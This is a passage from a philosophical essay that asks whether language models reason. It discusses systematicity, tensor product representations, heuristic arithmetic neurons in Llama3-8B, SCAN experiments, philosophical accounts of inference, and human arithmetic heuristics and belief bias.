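3. Structured symbols provide one. If thoughts consist of reusable parts, and mental processes respond to how the parts are arranged, then one operation handles every thought with the same structure.
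4. In a network whose units have no internal structure, any collection of abilities is possible, so a systematic collection would be an accident.
5. A network can be wired to contain structured symbols and operations on them, but it is then a way of building a classical system, much as transistors are a way of building a computer.
6. So a network either fails to explain systematic thought or offers no alternative to the classical view.

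Two imaginary machines show the difference between structured symbols and units with no internal structure. Whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on the classical machine's tape, the machine writes P. The same operation derives "A or B or C" from "(A or B or C) and (D or E or F)". The network has a unit for "A and B" and a unit for "A", connected so that activating the first activates the second. The label "A and B" helps people read the diagram, but no part of the unit stands for A. Inferring C from "C and D" takes another pair of units, which a builder could leave out. Fodor and Pylyshyn imagine a mind with gaps like this, which can infer one part of a conjunction when there are three or five parts but not when there are two, four or six.

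Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition of a classical system requires that the structure of the symbols causes the behaviour, but it does not require explicitly stored rules, and it allows many operations to happen at once. Heuristic neurons therefore do not fail this test just because they work in parallel. Fodor and Pylyshyn also accept that a mind may manage a short inference and fail on a much longer one of the same type. A model that subtracts three-digit numbers but not thirty-digit ones could therefore still be systematic, but one that solves 226 − 68 and cannot solve 227 − 68 could not.

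### Structure without symbols

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, replied that networks can represent structure without containing classical symbols. Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, describes a method called the tensor product representation. It treats each part of a structure as a filler and each position as a role, gives every filler and role its own list of numbers, and combines them as

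representation = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

where ⊗ means multiplying every number in the filler by every number in the role. In a made-up example, let John be (1, 2) and the girl (3, 1), and let the role of lover be (1, 1) and the role of loved one (1, −1). John as lover gives a grid with rows (1, 1) and (2, 2). The girl as loved one gives rows (3, −3) and (1, −1). Adding the grids gives (4, −2) and (3, 1), which stands for "John loves the girl".

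Multiplying each row by the lover role, adding across and halving the result recovers the lover. The rows give (4 − 2) / 2 = 1 and (3 + 1) / 2 = 2, which is the vector for John. The same steps with the loved-one role give 3 and 1, the vector for the girl. "The girl loves John" uses the same fillers and roles and is represented by the rows (4, 2) and (3, −1). A network that builds its representations this way and can represent one of the sentences can also represent the other.

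None of the four numbers in the grid belongs to John alone. In a classical system, the expression "A and B" contains "A" as a part, whereas here John can be recovered from the whole but is not a part of it. Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) reply in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* that if mental processes in such a network respond to the parts of its representations, the network implements a classical system, and that otherwise systematicity remains unexplained.

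They also want systematicity to follow from the architecture as a matter of law, as Queloz recounts in *Beyond Interpretability and Explainability*, so showing that a systematic network is possible is not enough. Tensor products do not meet that demand, because a network can equally well have one unit for "John as lover" and an unrelated unit for "John as loved one".

It is doubtful that classical systems meet the demand either. *Explainability Through Systematicity* (Queloz, 2025) takes this objection from other philosophers. A programmer can write a rule for statements with three parts but leave out the rule for statements with two. Symbols make a general rule easy to write, but the systematicity comes from the rule. If so, a network could be systematic because of its particular weights, just as a program is systematic because of its particular rules. The 1988 argument would then no longer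 count against networks in general.

Guarini's *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* defends such a position, arguing that tensor products give systematic representation without a classical architecture. Phillips and Halford report strong psychological evidence that people generalise by structure, and simulations in which two common types of network generalised less well than people did. Networks built on tensor products overcame this limitation. These results suggest that networks differ too much to be judged as a single class, and that transformers, which came later, have to be tested separately.

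### Doubts about the premise that thought is systematic

The conclusion of *Systematicity redux*, a later statement of the challenge, depends on thought being systematic, which some philosophers doubt. Fodor and Pylyshyn concede that nobody knows exactly how systematic natural languages are. Idioms are an exception, since knowing the words "kicked" and "bucket" does not help someone work out that "the man kicked the bucket" means he died. People also draw some inferences of a given form more readily than others, so the premise has to be about what people are able to think, not how well they do on each occasion.

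Another doubt is that the premise may be a conceptual truth rather than an empirical discovery. In Queloz's adaptation of an example from the philosopher Andy Clark, someone sells a "thinking robot", but all it can do is say "The cat is on the mat" when it sees a cat on a mat. We would deny that the robot thinks at all, rather than credit it with a single thought, because grasping a thought partly consists in being able to grasp related thoughts. If that is right, there are no unsystematic thinkers for the same reason that there are no married bachelors, and no special mechanism is needed to explain their absence. Fodor held instead that a mind with such gaps is conceivable but that, as a matter of fact, none exists.

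Queloz also questions the inference from systematic thinking to inner symbols. He draws on Gareth Evans, who suggested that someone who thinks that John is happy and that Harry is happy exercises the same ability twice, which we call having the concept of happiness. Systematic thought could then result from how people acquire and practise such abilities. Language models might acquire them too, since they learn from text written by systematic thinkers, but one still has to explain why learning from text would produce abilities that recombine rather than a very large store of memorized phrases.

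### Why 227 − 68 is a problem for a bag of heuristics

The range neuron in Llama3-8B that responds to results between 150 and 180 helps with both 226 − 68 = 158 and 227 − 68 = 159. Rules for even results and for results ending in 8 help only with the first problem. The second needs a rule for odd results or for results ending in 9, and finding a neuron for one rule gives no reason to expect a neuron for the other, or to expect it to be equally strong. The range neuron doesn't help with 249 − 68 = 181, because the result is outside its range. On this description, a bag of heuristics could solve one subtraction problem and fail on a similar one, even though some heuristics apply to both.

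Column subtraction also needs a new fact for 227 − 68, because it uses 17 − 8 = 9 where 226 − 68 used 16 − 8 = 8. Somebody who had forgotten that 17 − 8 is 9 would get 227 − 68 and 557 − 238 wrong, and also 170 − 80, which uses the same fact in the tens column. Gaps in column subtraction follow the structure of the problem because the procedure uses the same facts in every column. A missing rule in the ensemble for results ending in 9 would also cause a pattern of errors, but it would not affect results with a 9 in the tens place, because a different neuron detects those.

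Llama3-8B nevertheless gets 96% of subtractions right, so it usually succeeds on the neighbours of problems it can solve. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed for networks like this, but said that a connectionist must also explain what makes a network systematic.

Training might explain why a model that solves one addition problem also solves similar ones. Ordinary text contains all sorts of numbers, so the model may have learned enough separate rules to cover them, in which case it should do worse on numbers that are rare in the text. Another possible explanation is that the model uses one formula for every problem. The small network that adds modulo 113 gives the right answer the same lead over the other answers on every problem, so if it succeeds on 60 + 70, it also succeeds on 61 + 70. That network has no symbols made of parts, which counts against the 1988 claim that classical architecture is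 the only known mechanism for pervasive systematicity. The counterexample is narrow, though, because the network handles only 113 numbers and nothing like sentences inside sentences. The network's architecture also did not guarantee the result, since earlier in training the same network had memorised its answers.

The closest arithmetic counterpart to "the girl loves John" is 68 − 226, the reversal of 226 − 68. Nikankin and colleagues used no problems with negative results, so their circuit provides no evidence about the kind of reversal that the classical argument starts from.

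### SCAN and networks that practise recombining

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested the argument experimentally in 2018 with SCAN, a set of about 21,000 simple commands paired with the actions they call for. For example, "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. They trained recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time and were the standard choice before transformers. When the test commands were a random sample of the whole set, the networks got over 99% of them right.

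Then they trained networks on the command "jump" by itself and on the full range of commands with other verbs. A person who knows "walk twice" and "jump" can carry out "jump twice" without having seen it. The best network got about 1% of the new "jump" commands right. When they held out "turn left" in the same way, accuracy was about 90%, probably because the action of turning left occurs inside many other commands. Networks trained on short action sequences got at most about a fifth of the longer ones right. Like BERT on the logic problems, these networks did well on tests drawn from the training mixture and worse on tests that departed from it.

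In 2023, Lake and Baroni published a different result in *Nature*. They gave 25 people fourteen examples from an invented language, in which "dax" might mean a red circle and adding "fep" to a word might mean repeating its circle three times. People then interpreted new combinations correctly about 80% of the time. Lake and Baroni also trained a standard transformer on a long series of similar small puzzles. The words changed their meanings from one puzzle to the next, so the network could not rely on memorised meanings and had to work them out from the examples and recombine them.

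The trained network did about as well as the people and made similar mistakes. After comparable training on SCAN, it got less than 1% of the "jump" commands wrong. In a comment that Queloz quotes, Smolensky called the method a "breakthrough in the ability to train networks to be systematic". But the network failed completely on SCAN commands that required longer outputs than any in training.

This bears directly on the demand for a mechanism, because the training made recombination the only strategy that worked, which is a way to produce systematic networks without building in symbols. Queloz cautions that a high benchmark score does not answer the theoretical argument, since a defender of the classical view can reply that the network has learned to implement a symbol system. Settling that would require examining the network's internal workings, as the arithmetic studies do.

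### The same neurons for equations, code and word problems

A systematic subtracter should not care whether a problem arrives as an equation or as a story about apples. Language models do care. Naganna and colleagues gave three Llama models the same multiplications as equations, as Python code and as word problems, using all 2,520 pairs in their range with answers of at most 999. The percentages of correct answers were:

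| Model | Equation | Python code | Word problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0 | 73.3 | 48.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0 | 90.3 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4 | 96.9 | 65.3 |

The July 2026 study examines whether such gaps arise because the model has separate neurons for each format or because the same neurons do not always respond as they should. It covers all four operations, and most of its detail concerns Llama-3-8B.

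The researchers first located the layer where the answer becomes available. Simple classifiers trained on the vectors at the last position first predicted the answer more than half the time at layer 19 in all three formats. The two smaller models also reached this threshold at the same layer in every format, layer 18 in the larger and layer 14 in the smaller. The researchers then ranked MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards, separately for each format and operation, using 100 problems that the model solved correctly.

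Patching every neuron individually would take too long, so they first estimated its effect with a shortcut called attribution patching:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) × slope

Here a is the neuron's activation on the original prompt, a′ is its activation on a prompt with a different answer, and the slope measures how quickly the outcome changes with small changes in the activation. They then actually patched only the 2,000 neurons per layer with the highest estimates.

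The sets for the three formats overlapped most when they contained about 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and less as the researchers added lower-ranked neurons. The higher-ranked neurons are therefore more widely shared across formats than the lower-ranked ones. In Llama-3-8B, all three formats shared 784 neurons for addition, 803 for subtraction, 733 for multiplication and 768 for division. Each shared set is about a third of one per cent of the neurons in the layers searched.

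To test whether the shared neurons are sufficient, Naganna and colleagues kept them running and fixed all other MLP neurons in the late layers at their average activations. With larger shared sets, drawn from roughly the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer, performance on addition and subtraction came close to that of the full model. Multiplication and division recovered more slowly. To test whether the shared neurons are necessary, they fixed only those neurons at their averages, and performance fell rapidly. Fixing the same number of random neurons had little effect. Both tests left the attention heads and earlier layers intact, so the sufficiency result covers only the work of the late MLPs, not solving the problem from scratch.

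In one experiment, the researchers collected up to 600 problems per operation that the model solved in one format and failed in another. They copied the activations of the shared neurons at the last position from the successful run into the failing one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the failed equations for addition and subtraction. It corrected 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications, and about 90% of the failed divisions when the activations came from a word problem. When they came from code, the results for division were less stable and got worse as more neurons were copied, perhaps because the larger sets included neurons with activity specific to code. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none of the failures.

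Naganna and colleagues conclude that failures in one format come mostly from the state of a shared circuit and not from a separate circuit. Their repair, which copies the shared neurons' activations from a successful run into a failing one, is good evidence that these neurons can produce the answer in either format. It is weaker evidence about what caused the failure. The successful run had already arrived at the answer, and the shared neurons include those that raise the answer's score, so copying their activations comes close to giving the failing run the solution. A neuron's activation also depends entirely on its input, so if the shared neurons were in the wrong state, something earlier in the network, such as the heads that fetch the two numbers, must have given them the wrong input. Naganna and colleagues leave the attention heads to future work.

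They also checked whether the shared neurons play the same role in each format, labelling them with the heuristic types that Nikankin and colleagues had defined. Averaged over the four operations, only 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same set of label types in all three formats. The figure was 53.9% for addition and between 20% and 25% for the others. Shuffled labels would give far less, about 5% for addition and 1% for subtraction. Partial agreement was higher, with two formats sharing on average 75% of the label types that a neuron had in either of them. For addition, the number of labels for ranges of the result was almost constant, at 387 for equations, 389 for code and 411 for word problems. Labels for ranges of an operand varied more, at 167, 96 and 175. This is consistent with the model processing the operands differently in each format but producing the answer in a similar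 way.

So the bag of heuristics is not tied to the wording of a problem, and these neurons do not appear to be split into one set for equations and another for stories. But changing the wording leaves both numbers and the answer the same. Systematicity in the 1988 sense concerns changes to the parts, such as going from 226 − 68 to 227 − 68 or to 68 − 226, and the study did not test whether the neurons that handle one set of numbers also handle another. Its answers stop at 999, so it gives no evidence about larger numbers. Because the researchers found the neurons on problems that the model solves, the shared set could be systematic across formats and still fail on some numbers.

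### A more demanding standard

Queloz thinks that the debate since 1988 has settled on too modest an idea of systematicity. He calls the recombination of the parts of single thoughts microsystematicity, and he believes that recent networks have made that challenge much less difficult. An older ideal, which he traces to eighteenth-century philosophers such as Kant, concerns how a whole body of thought fits together. It should have no contradictions or obvious gaps, its claims should support one another, and it should bring particular cases under general principles, preferably few of them. He calls this macrosystematicity. It comes in degrees, whereas he treats microsystematicity as all or nothing.

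Researchers can test this standard on a model's answers without examining its neurons. For example, a model that answers 158 to 226 − 68 should answer 226 to 158 + 68. Llama3-8B gets 96% of subtractions and 97% of additions right. If its errors on the two operations are unrelated, its answers will contradict each other in about 7% of such pairs.

For Queloz, how systematic a model needs to be depends on the purposes that systematic thought serves in a given use. A 7% rate of contradiction, for example, matters more in bookkeeping than in a rough estimate. The model's internal organisation affects that rate. A model that subtracted a number from 226 by searching for what must be added to that number to make 226 would tend to make matching errors in addition and subtraction. In Llama3-8B, the top neurons for different operations overlap only partly, so its addition and subtraction rules can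 go wrong separately.

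## Whether executing an algorithm is necessary or sufficient for reasoning

A pocket calculator executes an exact algorithm for subtraction, but people do not usually say that it reasons. Someone who comes home to a wet lawn and concludes that it has rained is reasoning, even though a sprinkler could have wet the grass. So executing an algorithm does not seem sufficient for reasoning, and executing an exact one does not seem necessary. The person's brain may have to run some procedure to infer rain from the wet lawn, and that procedure would be an algorithm in the broad sense. But the brain presumably also runs an algorithm in that sense to control breathing, so the broad sense does not distinguish reasoning from other processes.

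Philosophers disagree about what the calculator lacks, and a single example makes their answers easier to compare. A shopkeeper believes that she had 226 apples this morning and has sold 68, and concludes that 158 are left. A language model receives the same two facts, and a bag of heuristic neurons produces "158".

### The taking condition

The philosopher Paul Boghossian, in *What is inference?* (2012), uses "inference" for reasoning with beliefs, in which a person starts with some beliefs and ends by adding or dropping some. In his example, he wakes up, recalls that it rained last night, and concludes that the streets are wet. This takes little effort, but it is conscious and voluntary. He sets aside automatic processing below awareness, such as detecting which of two objects is further away.

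Boghossian's taking condition requires that the thinker take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of this. It is meant to exclude cases in which some beliefs merely cause another. If the shopkeeper's two beliefs set off a seizure that left her believing that 158 apples remained, her belief would be true, but she would not have inferred it.

For the bag of heuristics to meet this condition, the model would need a state that represents the two numbers as supporting 158 and helps produce the answer. None of the known heuristic neurons does this, but no single neuron in the shopkeeper's brain does either, and the condition applies to the whole thinker. The shopkeeper could meet it even if she found the answer by rough cues, such as noticing that it must be near 160 and end in 8. The taking condition therefore allows heuristics, but it excludes systems that have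 no beliefs or never take one belief to support another.

### Carroll's regress

Lewis Carroll published a dialogue in 1895 that creates a problem for this condition. In a version about the apples, a tortoise accepts that there were 226 apples and that the shopkeeper sold 68, but asks Achilles why it must accept that 158 are left. Achilles answers that if the first two statements are true, the third must be. The tortoise accepts this too, adds it to the list of premises, and asks why it must accept the conclusion given all three. Achilles needs a fourth premise, then a fifth, and never reaches the conclusion.

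If taking the premises to support the conclusion is itself a belief, it looks like one more premise. The shopkeeper would then also have to take this belief, together with her beliefs about the apples, to support the conclusion. The philosopher Nicholas Shea describes the difficulty as how to satisfy the condition without requiring an explicit belief about one's other beliefs.

Some philosophers respond by giving up the taking condition. Wright (2012) agrees with Boghossian that treating the process as unconscious does not remove the regress while the condition is kept, and concludes that we should drop the condition. Smithies argues in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that the condition cannot account for all the knowledge we ordinarily think we gain by inference, though he does not claim that it is incoherent. Boghossian has kept the condition and answered critics in *Delimiting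 the Boundaries of Inference* (2018).

A weaker form of taking may also be enough for reasoning. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) argue in *Inferential Transitions* that a thinker implicitly takes the premises to support the conclusion when a rule built into the mind's architecture guides the step. On this view, the bag of heuristics would need to contain a subtraction rule that guides the answer rather than merely fits it.

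The regress also shows that every reasoner must at some point move from premises to conclusion without consulting another statement that permits the move. So the fact that a network's weights produce "158" without a stated rule of subtraction does not count against the claim that it reasons. A person who follows written instructions for borrowing must also apply them without written instructions for doing so.

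### Following a rule

In *Comments on Boghossian* (2012), John Broome sets the taking condition aside because it does not fit reasoning about what to do. Suppose the shopkeeper intends to restock, believes that she must phone her supplier to do so, and therefore intends to phone. The statement that she restocks is not evidence that she phones, so taking it as support cannot be what makes her thinking count as reasoning.

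*What is Reasoning?* (McHugh and Way, 2017) describes Broome's account, on which a person reasons when conscious attitudes, such as beliefs, cause a new one whose content the person constructs by following a rule. Following a rule means having a certain kind of disposition. The result must also be disposed to seem right to the person, who must be able to check it, for example by going through the process again.

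For the apples, the rule might be "from believing that there were m and that n have gone, move to believing that m − n are left". The bag of heuristics does not have to be perfect to follow this rule, because a person can follow a rule and still misapply it. Checking the answer is harder, because a network that always picks the highest-scoring token gives the same answer to the same prompt, so rerunning it would never expose a mistake. The model would have to check another way, such as by adding 68 to 158, and treat a mismatch as a reason to withdraw its answer. It would also need beliefs, and on Broome's account these must be conscious.

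McHugh and Way object that following a rule for changing one's attitudes isn't enough for reasoning. Someone with a fear of spiders might follow the rule of dropping any thought that a spider is nearby. That person is managing a phobia and need not be reasoning. Broome considers a person who moves from "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the snow will melt" to "I hear trumpets", and says that this person is reasoning if they follow a rule. McHugh and Way reply that someone could follow this rule while knowing that the weather has nothing to do with trumpets. So a system could, like the calculator, execute a precise procedure without reasoning, even if it had real beliefs.

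### Aiming to get things right

McHugh and Way add that reasoning is a way of revising one's attitudes, regulated by the aim of getting fitting ones, which for beliefs means true ones. This view allows for bad reasoning, since a person can pursue an aim badly. It also avoids a regress, because they think a person can be sensitive to whether a rule preserves truth without representing that it does.

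The evidence for such an aim is how people control their use of rules. People normally stop using a pattern of argument when they realise it is fallacious. Someone who usually believes what people say makes an exception for a known liar. If the shopkeeper remembers that she threw away ten rotten apples, she changes her count of the apples left from 158 to 148.

A bag of heuristics would therefore count as reasoning only if it belonged to a system that drops "158" when it learns about the rotten apples and stops relying on cues that prove misleading. The neurons' weights stay fixed while the model runs, so this control would have to come from elsewhere, such as earlier layers that change the neurons' inputs or a check that the model writes out. The arithmetic studies mostly used bare equations and did not look for this kind of control.

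Training pushes the heuristics towards right answers, but it may not give them the kind of aim that reasoning requires. McHugh and Way distinguish the function of a heart, which comes from selection, from the aim of building a house, which guides the builder during the work. They argue that the aim of reasoning is like the builder's. Training resembles selection, so by itself it would give the heuristics at most a function like the heart's.

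In *What is Good Reasoning?* (2016), McHugh and Way define good reasoning as the kind that leads from fitting attitudes to further fitting ones, other things being equal. This definition does not require exact rules, so a heuristic that usually leads from truth to truth could meet it. In *Goodness-Fixing Isn't Good Enough* (2018), Hlobil argues that their account does not satisfactorily explain what is wrong with reasoning in a way that one believes to be bad, such as concluding that 158 apples are left while thinking that this does not follow. Defenders of the taking condition can explain the mistake by pointing out that such a person does not take the premises to support the conclusion.

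### Reasoning without a conscious reasoner

All these accounts concern conscious reasoning by a person. If language models lack beliefs, they do not reason under these accounts, whatever their neurons compute. Millière and Buckner report that many philosophers and cognitive scientists find such accounts too demanding, because they exclude unconscious reasoning and much of what animals do. The alternative is to define reasoning by what a system's internal states do.

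One approach, taken from Shea, is to test whether a computation depends on the particular contents it works on. Completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" depends on the particular words, whereas applying the rule "from P, and if P then Q, infer Q" doesn't depend on what P and Q are. The heuristic neurons in Llama3-8B pass part of this test, because the ones used for equations, code and word problems alike would presumably also work if a word problem about apples were changed to one about pears. But they depend on the particular numbers, and more so than column subtraction does.

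Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum set a stricter standard for the core of inference. They require representations with sentence-like structure and a logical rule directed at preserving truth. No one has shown that a bag of heuristics that recognises ranges and remainders has either. Buckner proposes a lower bound for inference, meant to include animals, that allows a system to reason by judging similarity, guided by heuristics that suit its environment. Millière and Buckner say that a language model would meet a minimal standard of this kind if general procedures that respond to structure, rather than memorised input-output pairs, guided its internal transitions. The heuristic neurons might qualify, depending on how far their rules extend beyond the numbers researchers have tested.

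A network can also start by relying on shallow heuristics and develop a general mechanism later in training. Millière and Buckner describe a transformer that did this while learning to trace the values of variables through short programs. Its early heuristics were tied to particular contents, but the later mechanism worked for any variable or value. Like the network that adds modulo 113, this was a small model with one task.

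### Two papers that deny that models reason

In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) starts from definitions of reasoning as thinking logically and systematically. He describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a function κ that assigns to each context x a probability κ(y | x) for each continuation y. He defines two measures of how closely such a function conforms to logic.

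The first covers changes of wording that preserve the logic of a problem. If t(x) is the reworded context and V is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, then

V(κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε

must hold for every such rewording. The second covers valid inferences. Whenever y follows from x by a given rule,

κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

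For example, suppose a model gives the right answer, 158, a probability of 0.8 and 168 a probability of 0.2 when the problem is about apples, and 0.6 and 0.4 when it is about pears. The distance between the two distributions is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2, so ε is at least 0.2. The lower probability for the right answer is 0.6, so δ is at least 0.4. For a system that always followed the rule, ε and δ would both be zero.

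Højer argues that training rewards a model for matching text and does not enforce either property. On this view, any consistency is a statistical regularity learned from the data, and he would call the process "inference" in the statistician's sense of generalising from a sample. Boghossian uses the word in almost the opposite sense, for something a thinker does with beliefs.

Describing a system as a Markov kernel does not by itself support this conclusion. A program that reads a limited amount of text and subtracts in columns is also a Markov kernel, one that gives 158 a probability of 1. A system can also learn a rule that its training did not enforce, as the modular network did when it learned a general method. Millière and Buckner call a related mistake the redescription fallacy, which is to conclude that a model does nothing but predict tokens from the fact that it was trained to predict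 them.

Højer's better evidence is that models violate these properties. For example, Llama-3-8B's accuracy at the same multiplications changes with the format. But this evidence counts against reasoning only if reasoning must be consistent. A survey that Højer criticises for unclear definitions also describes informal reasoning, which relies on intuition, experience and common sense. A model that works by heuristics might reason in that sense.

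*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) discusses abduction, a less strict kind of reasoning that goes from an observation to a possible explanation, such as from a wet lawn to rain. Asked why a car might not start on a cold morning, a model may suggest a weak battery or thick oil and then judge the battery more likely. Floridi and colleagues say that this only looks like abduction, because the model reproduces the form of explanations people have written and cannot check whether an explanation is true. They describe models as having an abductive appearance and a stochastic core, meaning that the models generate text from learned probabilities.

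A stochastic system can still follow a rule. A model set to choose the most probable token always gives the same answer to the apple problem. Floridi and colleagues themselves point out that randomness can depend on the level of description. If Jones wears a suit exactly when his morning coin toss comes up heads, his clothes look random to anyone who cannot see the coin.

They also consider the hidden text that GPT-5.1, then OpenAI's latest model, writes before answering. They do not think this text changes anything, since the model also produces it by predicting tokens. They add that a future model with an "abduction engine" would support their view, because it would show that models need one. Here they assume that an engine must come from outside, and do not address the possibility that a network acquires a general procedure by learning to predict tokens, as some small networks have.

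Floridi and colleagues also write that a language model "proves nothing", but about five months later an OpenAI model produced a proof of an open mathematical problem. They could reply that a text can be a valid proof even if the process that wrote it was not reasoning. In that case, models' success or failure on hard problems would no longer be evidence for their view, and their view would rest on the claim that models lack understanding and contact with the world.

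### Replies to the debunking arguments

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine two common arguments that language models have no mental states or abilities. One appeals to failures of generalisation. If a student does well on a tutor's own arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other people's, the tutor will suspect that the student memorised the answers. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this form of argument but warn that a failure may have another cause. Models have miscounted the letters in "strawberry" because they receive the word in chunks, which is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning.

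The other argument appeals to how a model came about or how it works, such as that it "just" predicts the next token or multiplies matrices. Such an explanation can replace one in terms of reasoning only if the two compete and it is the better one. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that they usually compete. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both a next-word prediction task and a logic problem. They also point out that matrix multiplication explains every possible output equally well, so it doesn't predict any particular one.

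Researchers can use the heuristics findings to predict which problems a model will get wrong when certain neurons are switched off. The findings conflict with the claim that the model does arithmetic by borrowing and carrying. Whether they also conflict with the claim that it reasons depends on whether reasoning can consist of heuristics, which the findings cannot settle.

Grzankowski and colleagues defend a cautious view they call modest inflationism. It allows people to attribute a mental state to a model if the model satisfies a plausible, undemanding account of that state. On one such account, a belief is an internal state with the right content and causal role. A model would believe that 158 apples are left if it had a state with that content that led it to accept an order for 150 apples and refuse one for 160. A bag of heuristics could produce such a state. But Grzankowski and colleagues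 list "rational deliberation" among the states that may demand much more, so their defence of attributing beliefs to language models does not automatically extend to reasoning.

### If the model subtracted in columns

If engineers replaced the model's heuristic neurons with circuitry that subtracts in columns without error, and changed nothing else, the model would execute a textbook algorithm whenever someone asked about the apples.

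If the model had a perfect subtraction circuit instead of heuristics, Boghossian would have no more reason to say that it takes the numbers to support the answer. McHugh and Way would still ask whether it gives up the answer 158 on learning about the rotten apples, and the circuit would not help with that, because the model has to know what to subtract. Floridi and colleagues would still say that the model has no contact with apples and no concept of truth. These objections apply whether the model uses heuristics or an algorithm, so finding heuristics is not evidence for them.

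Other verdicts would change. Højer's ε and δ would fall to zero for subtraction, as long as the model passed the right numbers to the circuit. Arguments from failures of generalisation could no longer use arithmetic examples. On accounts that require a procedure to work regardless of content, there would be a much stronger case that the model is reasoning when it subtracts. Whether heuristic neurons form a general procedure matters most on those accounts.

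People who say that a model does not reason *because* it uses heuristics have to accept that a general rule would remove their objection. The calculator already has such a rule, so they must either say that the calculator reasons or name something else that reasoning requires. If they name beliefs or an aim, they also need to explain why a system with those would fail to reason when it used heuristics, since the person looking at the wet lawn uses heuristics and still reasons.

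## Human use of heuristics and the charge of a double standard

People understandably use heuristics to infer rain from a wet lawn, because no exact procedure exists for that inference. Schools teach an exact procedure for subtraction, but people still do simple arithmetic in several ways, some of which resemble the partial rules inside Llama3-8B.

### Several methods for the same sum

When Groen and Parkman timed first graders on single-digit additions in 1972, the size of the smaller number best predicted how long a child took. Children seemed to start from the larger number and count up, solving 6 + 3 by counting "seven, eight, nine". *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic* reports that each extra unit added about 410 milliseconds for children and 20 for adults. Adults would have to count fifty numbers a second to be that fast, so Groen and Parkman proposed that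 adults retrieve the answer from memory.

In 1987 Robert Siegler timed children from kindergarten to second grade as they did sums, and asked them after each one how they had got the answer. As in earlier studies, their average times fitted counting up from the larger number, but the children reported using that method on only about a third of the sums. On the others they remembered the answer, counted out both numbers from one, broke the problem into easier pieces or guessed. Siegler argued that a child keeps several competing strategies, and that practice changes how often each is used. The children also chose sensibly, using memory for easy sums and counting for harder ones. His result is also a warning for research on language models, because a single procedure can fit the average well and still describe only a minority of cases.

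LeFevre, Sadesky and Bisanz reported in 1996 that university students said they had retrieved the answer from memory for only about 70% of single-digit additions. According to *Decade effects in mental addition*, people are more likely to count than to retrieve when the sum passes 10, and they often solve 6 + 7 by adding 4 to reach 10 and then adding 3. With larger multiplications, participants in *Automatic activation of the shared-digit network in the solution of complex multiplication* retrieved the answer to between 6% and 45% of problems, depending on the type, and did so least often when the problem needed a carry. These figures depend on people describing their own methods correctly, and psychologists still disagree about how adults solve very small sums. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting*, defend the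 theory that adults count quickly and automatically, against colleagues who think that adults remember the answers.

Most of the methods people use for arithmetic are not heuristics, because they give the right answer whenever they are carried out correctly. For 5 + 7, *When is working memory important for arithmetic?* lists remembering 12, going through 5 + 5 = 10 and 10 + 2 = 12, and counting on seven from 5. The first is lookup and the other two are exact procedures.

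Heuristics are easier to see when people judge an answer that someone else proposes. Krueger and Hallford found in 1984 that people reject a false sum faster when its parity is wrong, as in 4 + 3 = 8. A sum is even exactly when both numbers are even or both are odd, so an answer with the wrong parity must be false, though one with the right parity may be false too. Ashcraft and Battaglia found in 1978 that people also reject an answer faster when it is far from the correct one. These two cues closely resemble the parity and range neurons in Llama3-8B, although people use them to reject an answer and the neurons help to produce one. For multiplication, Lochy and colleagues argued in 2000 that three in four products are even, so the parity effect may instead arise because people find even products more familiar.

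In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton showed that many of children's mistakes in written subtraction come from a faulty procedure, or "bug", that the child follows consistently. With one common bug, the child takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column and never borrows, so 226 − 68 becomes 242. A child who borrows but forgets to reduce the next column gets 268. A teacher who knows the bug can predict the child's answers to new problems. The child is executing a precise algorithm that computes something other than subtraction. If reasoning required only an orderly procedure, the child who answers 242 would have a better claim to be reasoning than a model that reaches the correct answer, 158, through overlapping rules.

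### The selection task and belief bias

Logic problems give better evidence that people rely on heuristics. In the selection task, which Peter Wason introduced in the 1960s, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7. Participants must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 3 could. Most people choose D, but then pick 3 far more often than 7. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which even mathematics students and academic mathematicians solved an abstract version less than half the time.

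The heuristic "choose the cards that the rule mentions" would produce this mistake. Evans and Lynch tested the idea in 1973 by adding a "not" to the rule, so that a card with a D on one side does *not* have a 3 on the other. The cards to turn over are now D and 3, the same two that the rule mentions. Most people got it right, though their logical reasoning had probably not improved.

Familiar content also helps. Suppose the cards stand for people in a bar and show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16", and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be 21 or older. Many more people see that they should check the beer drinker and the sixteen-year-old. In a 1982 experiment by Griggs and Cox, about three-quarters of participants solved a drinking-age version and none solved an abstract one.

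Changes of this kind are content effects, in which the familiarity or believability of the subject matter alters a logical judgement. They also occur with syllogisms such as "All students read. Some people who read are professors. Therefore some students are professors." This is invalid, since the professors who read need not be students. People are more likely to miss the same flaw when "are professors" is replaced with "write essays", because it is true that some students write essays.

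Evans, Barston and Pollard measured this belief bias in 1983 by combining valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions. Averaged over their three experiments, participants accepted these percentages of the arguments:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89 | 56 |
| Invalid argument | 71 | 10 |

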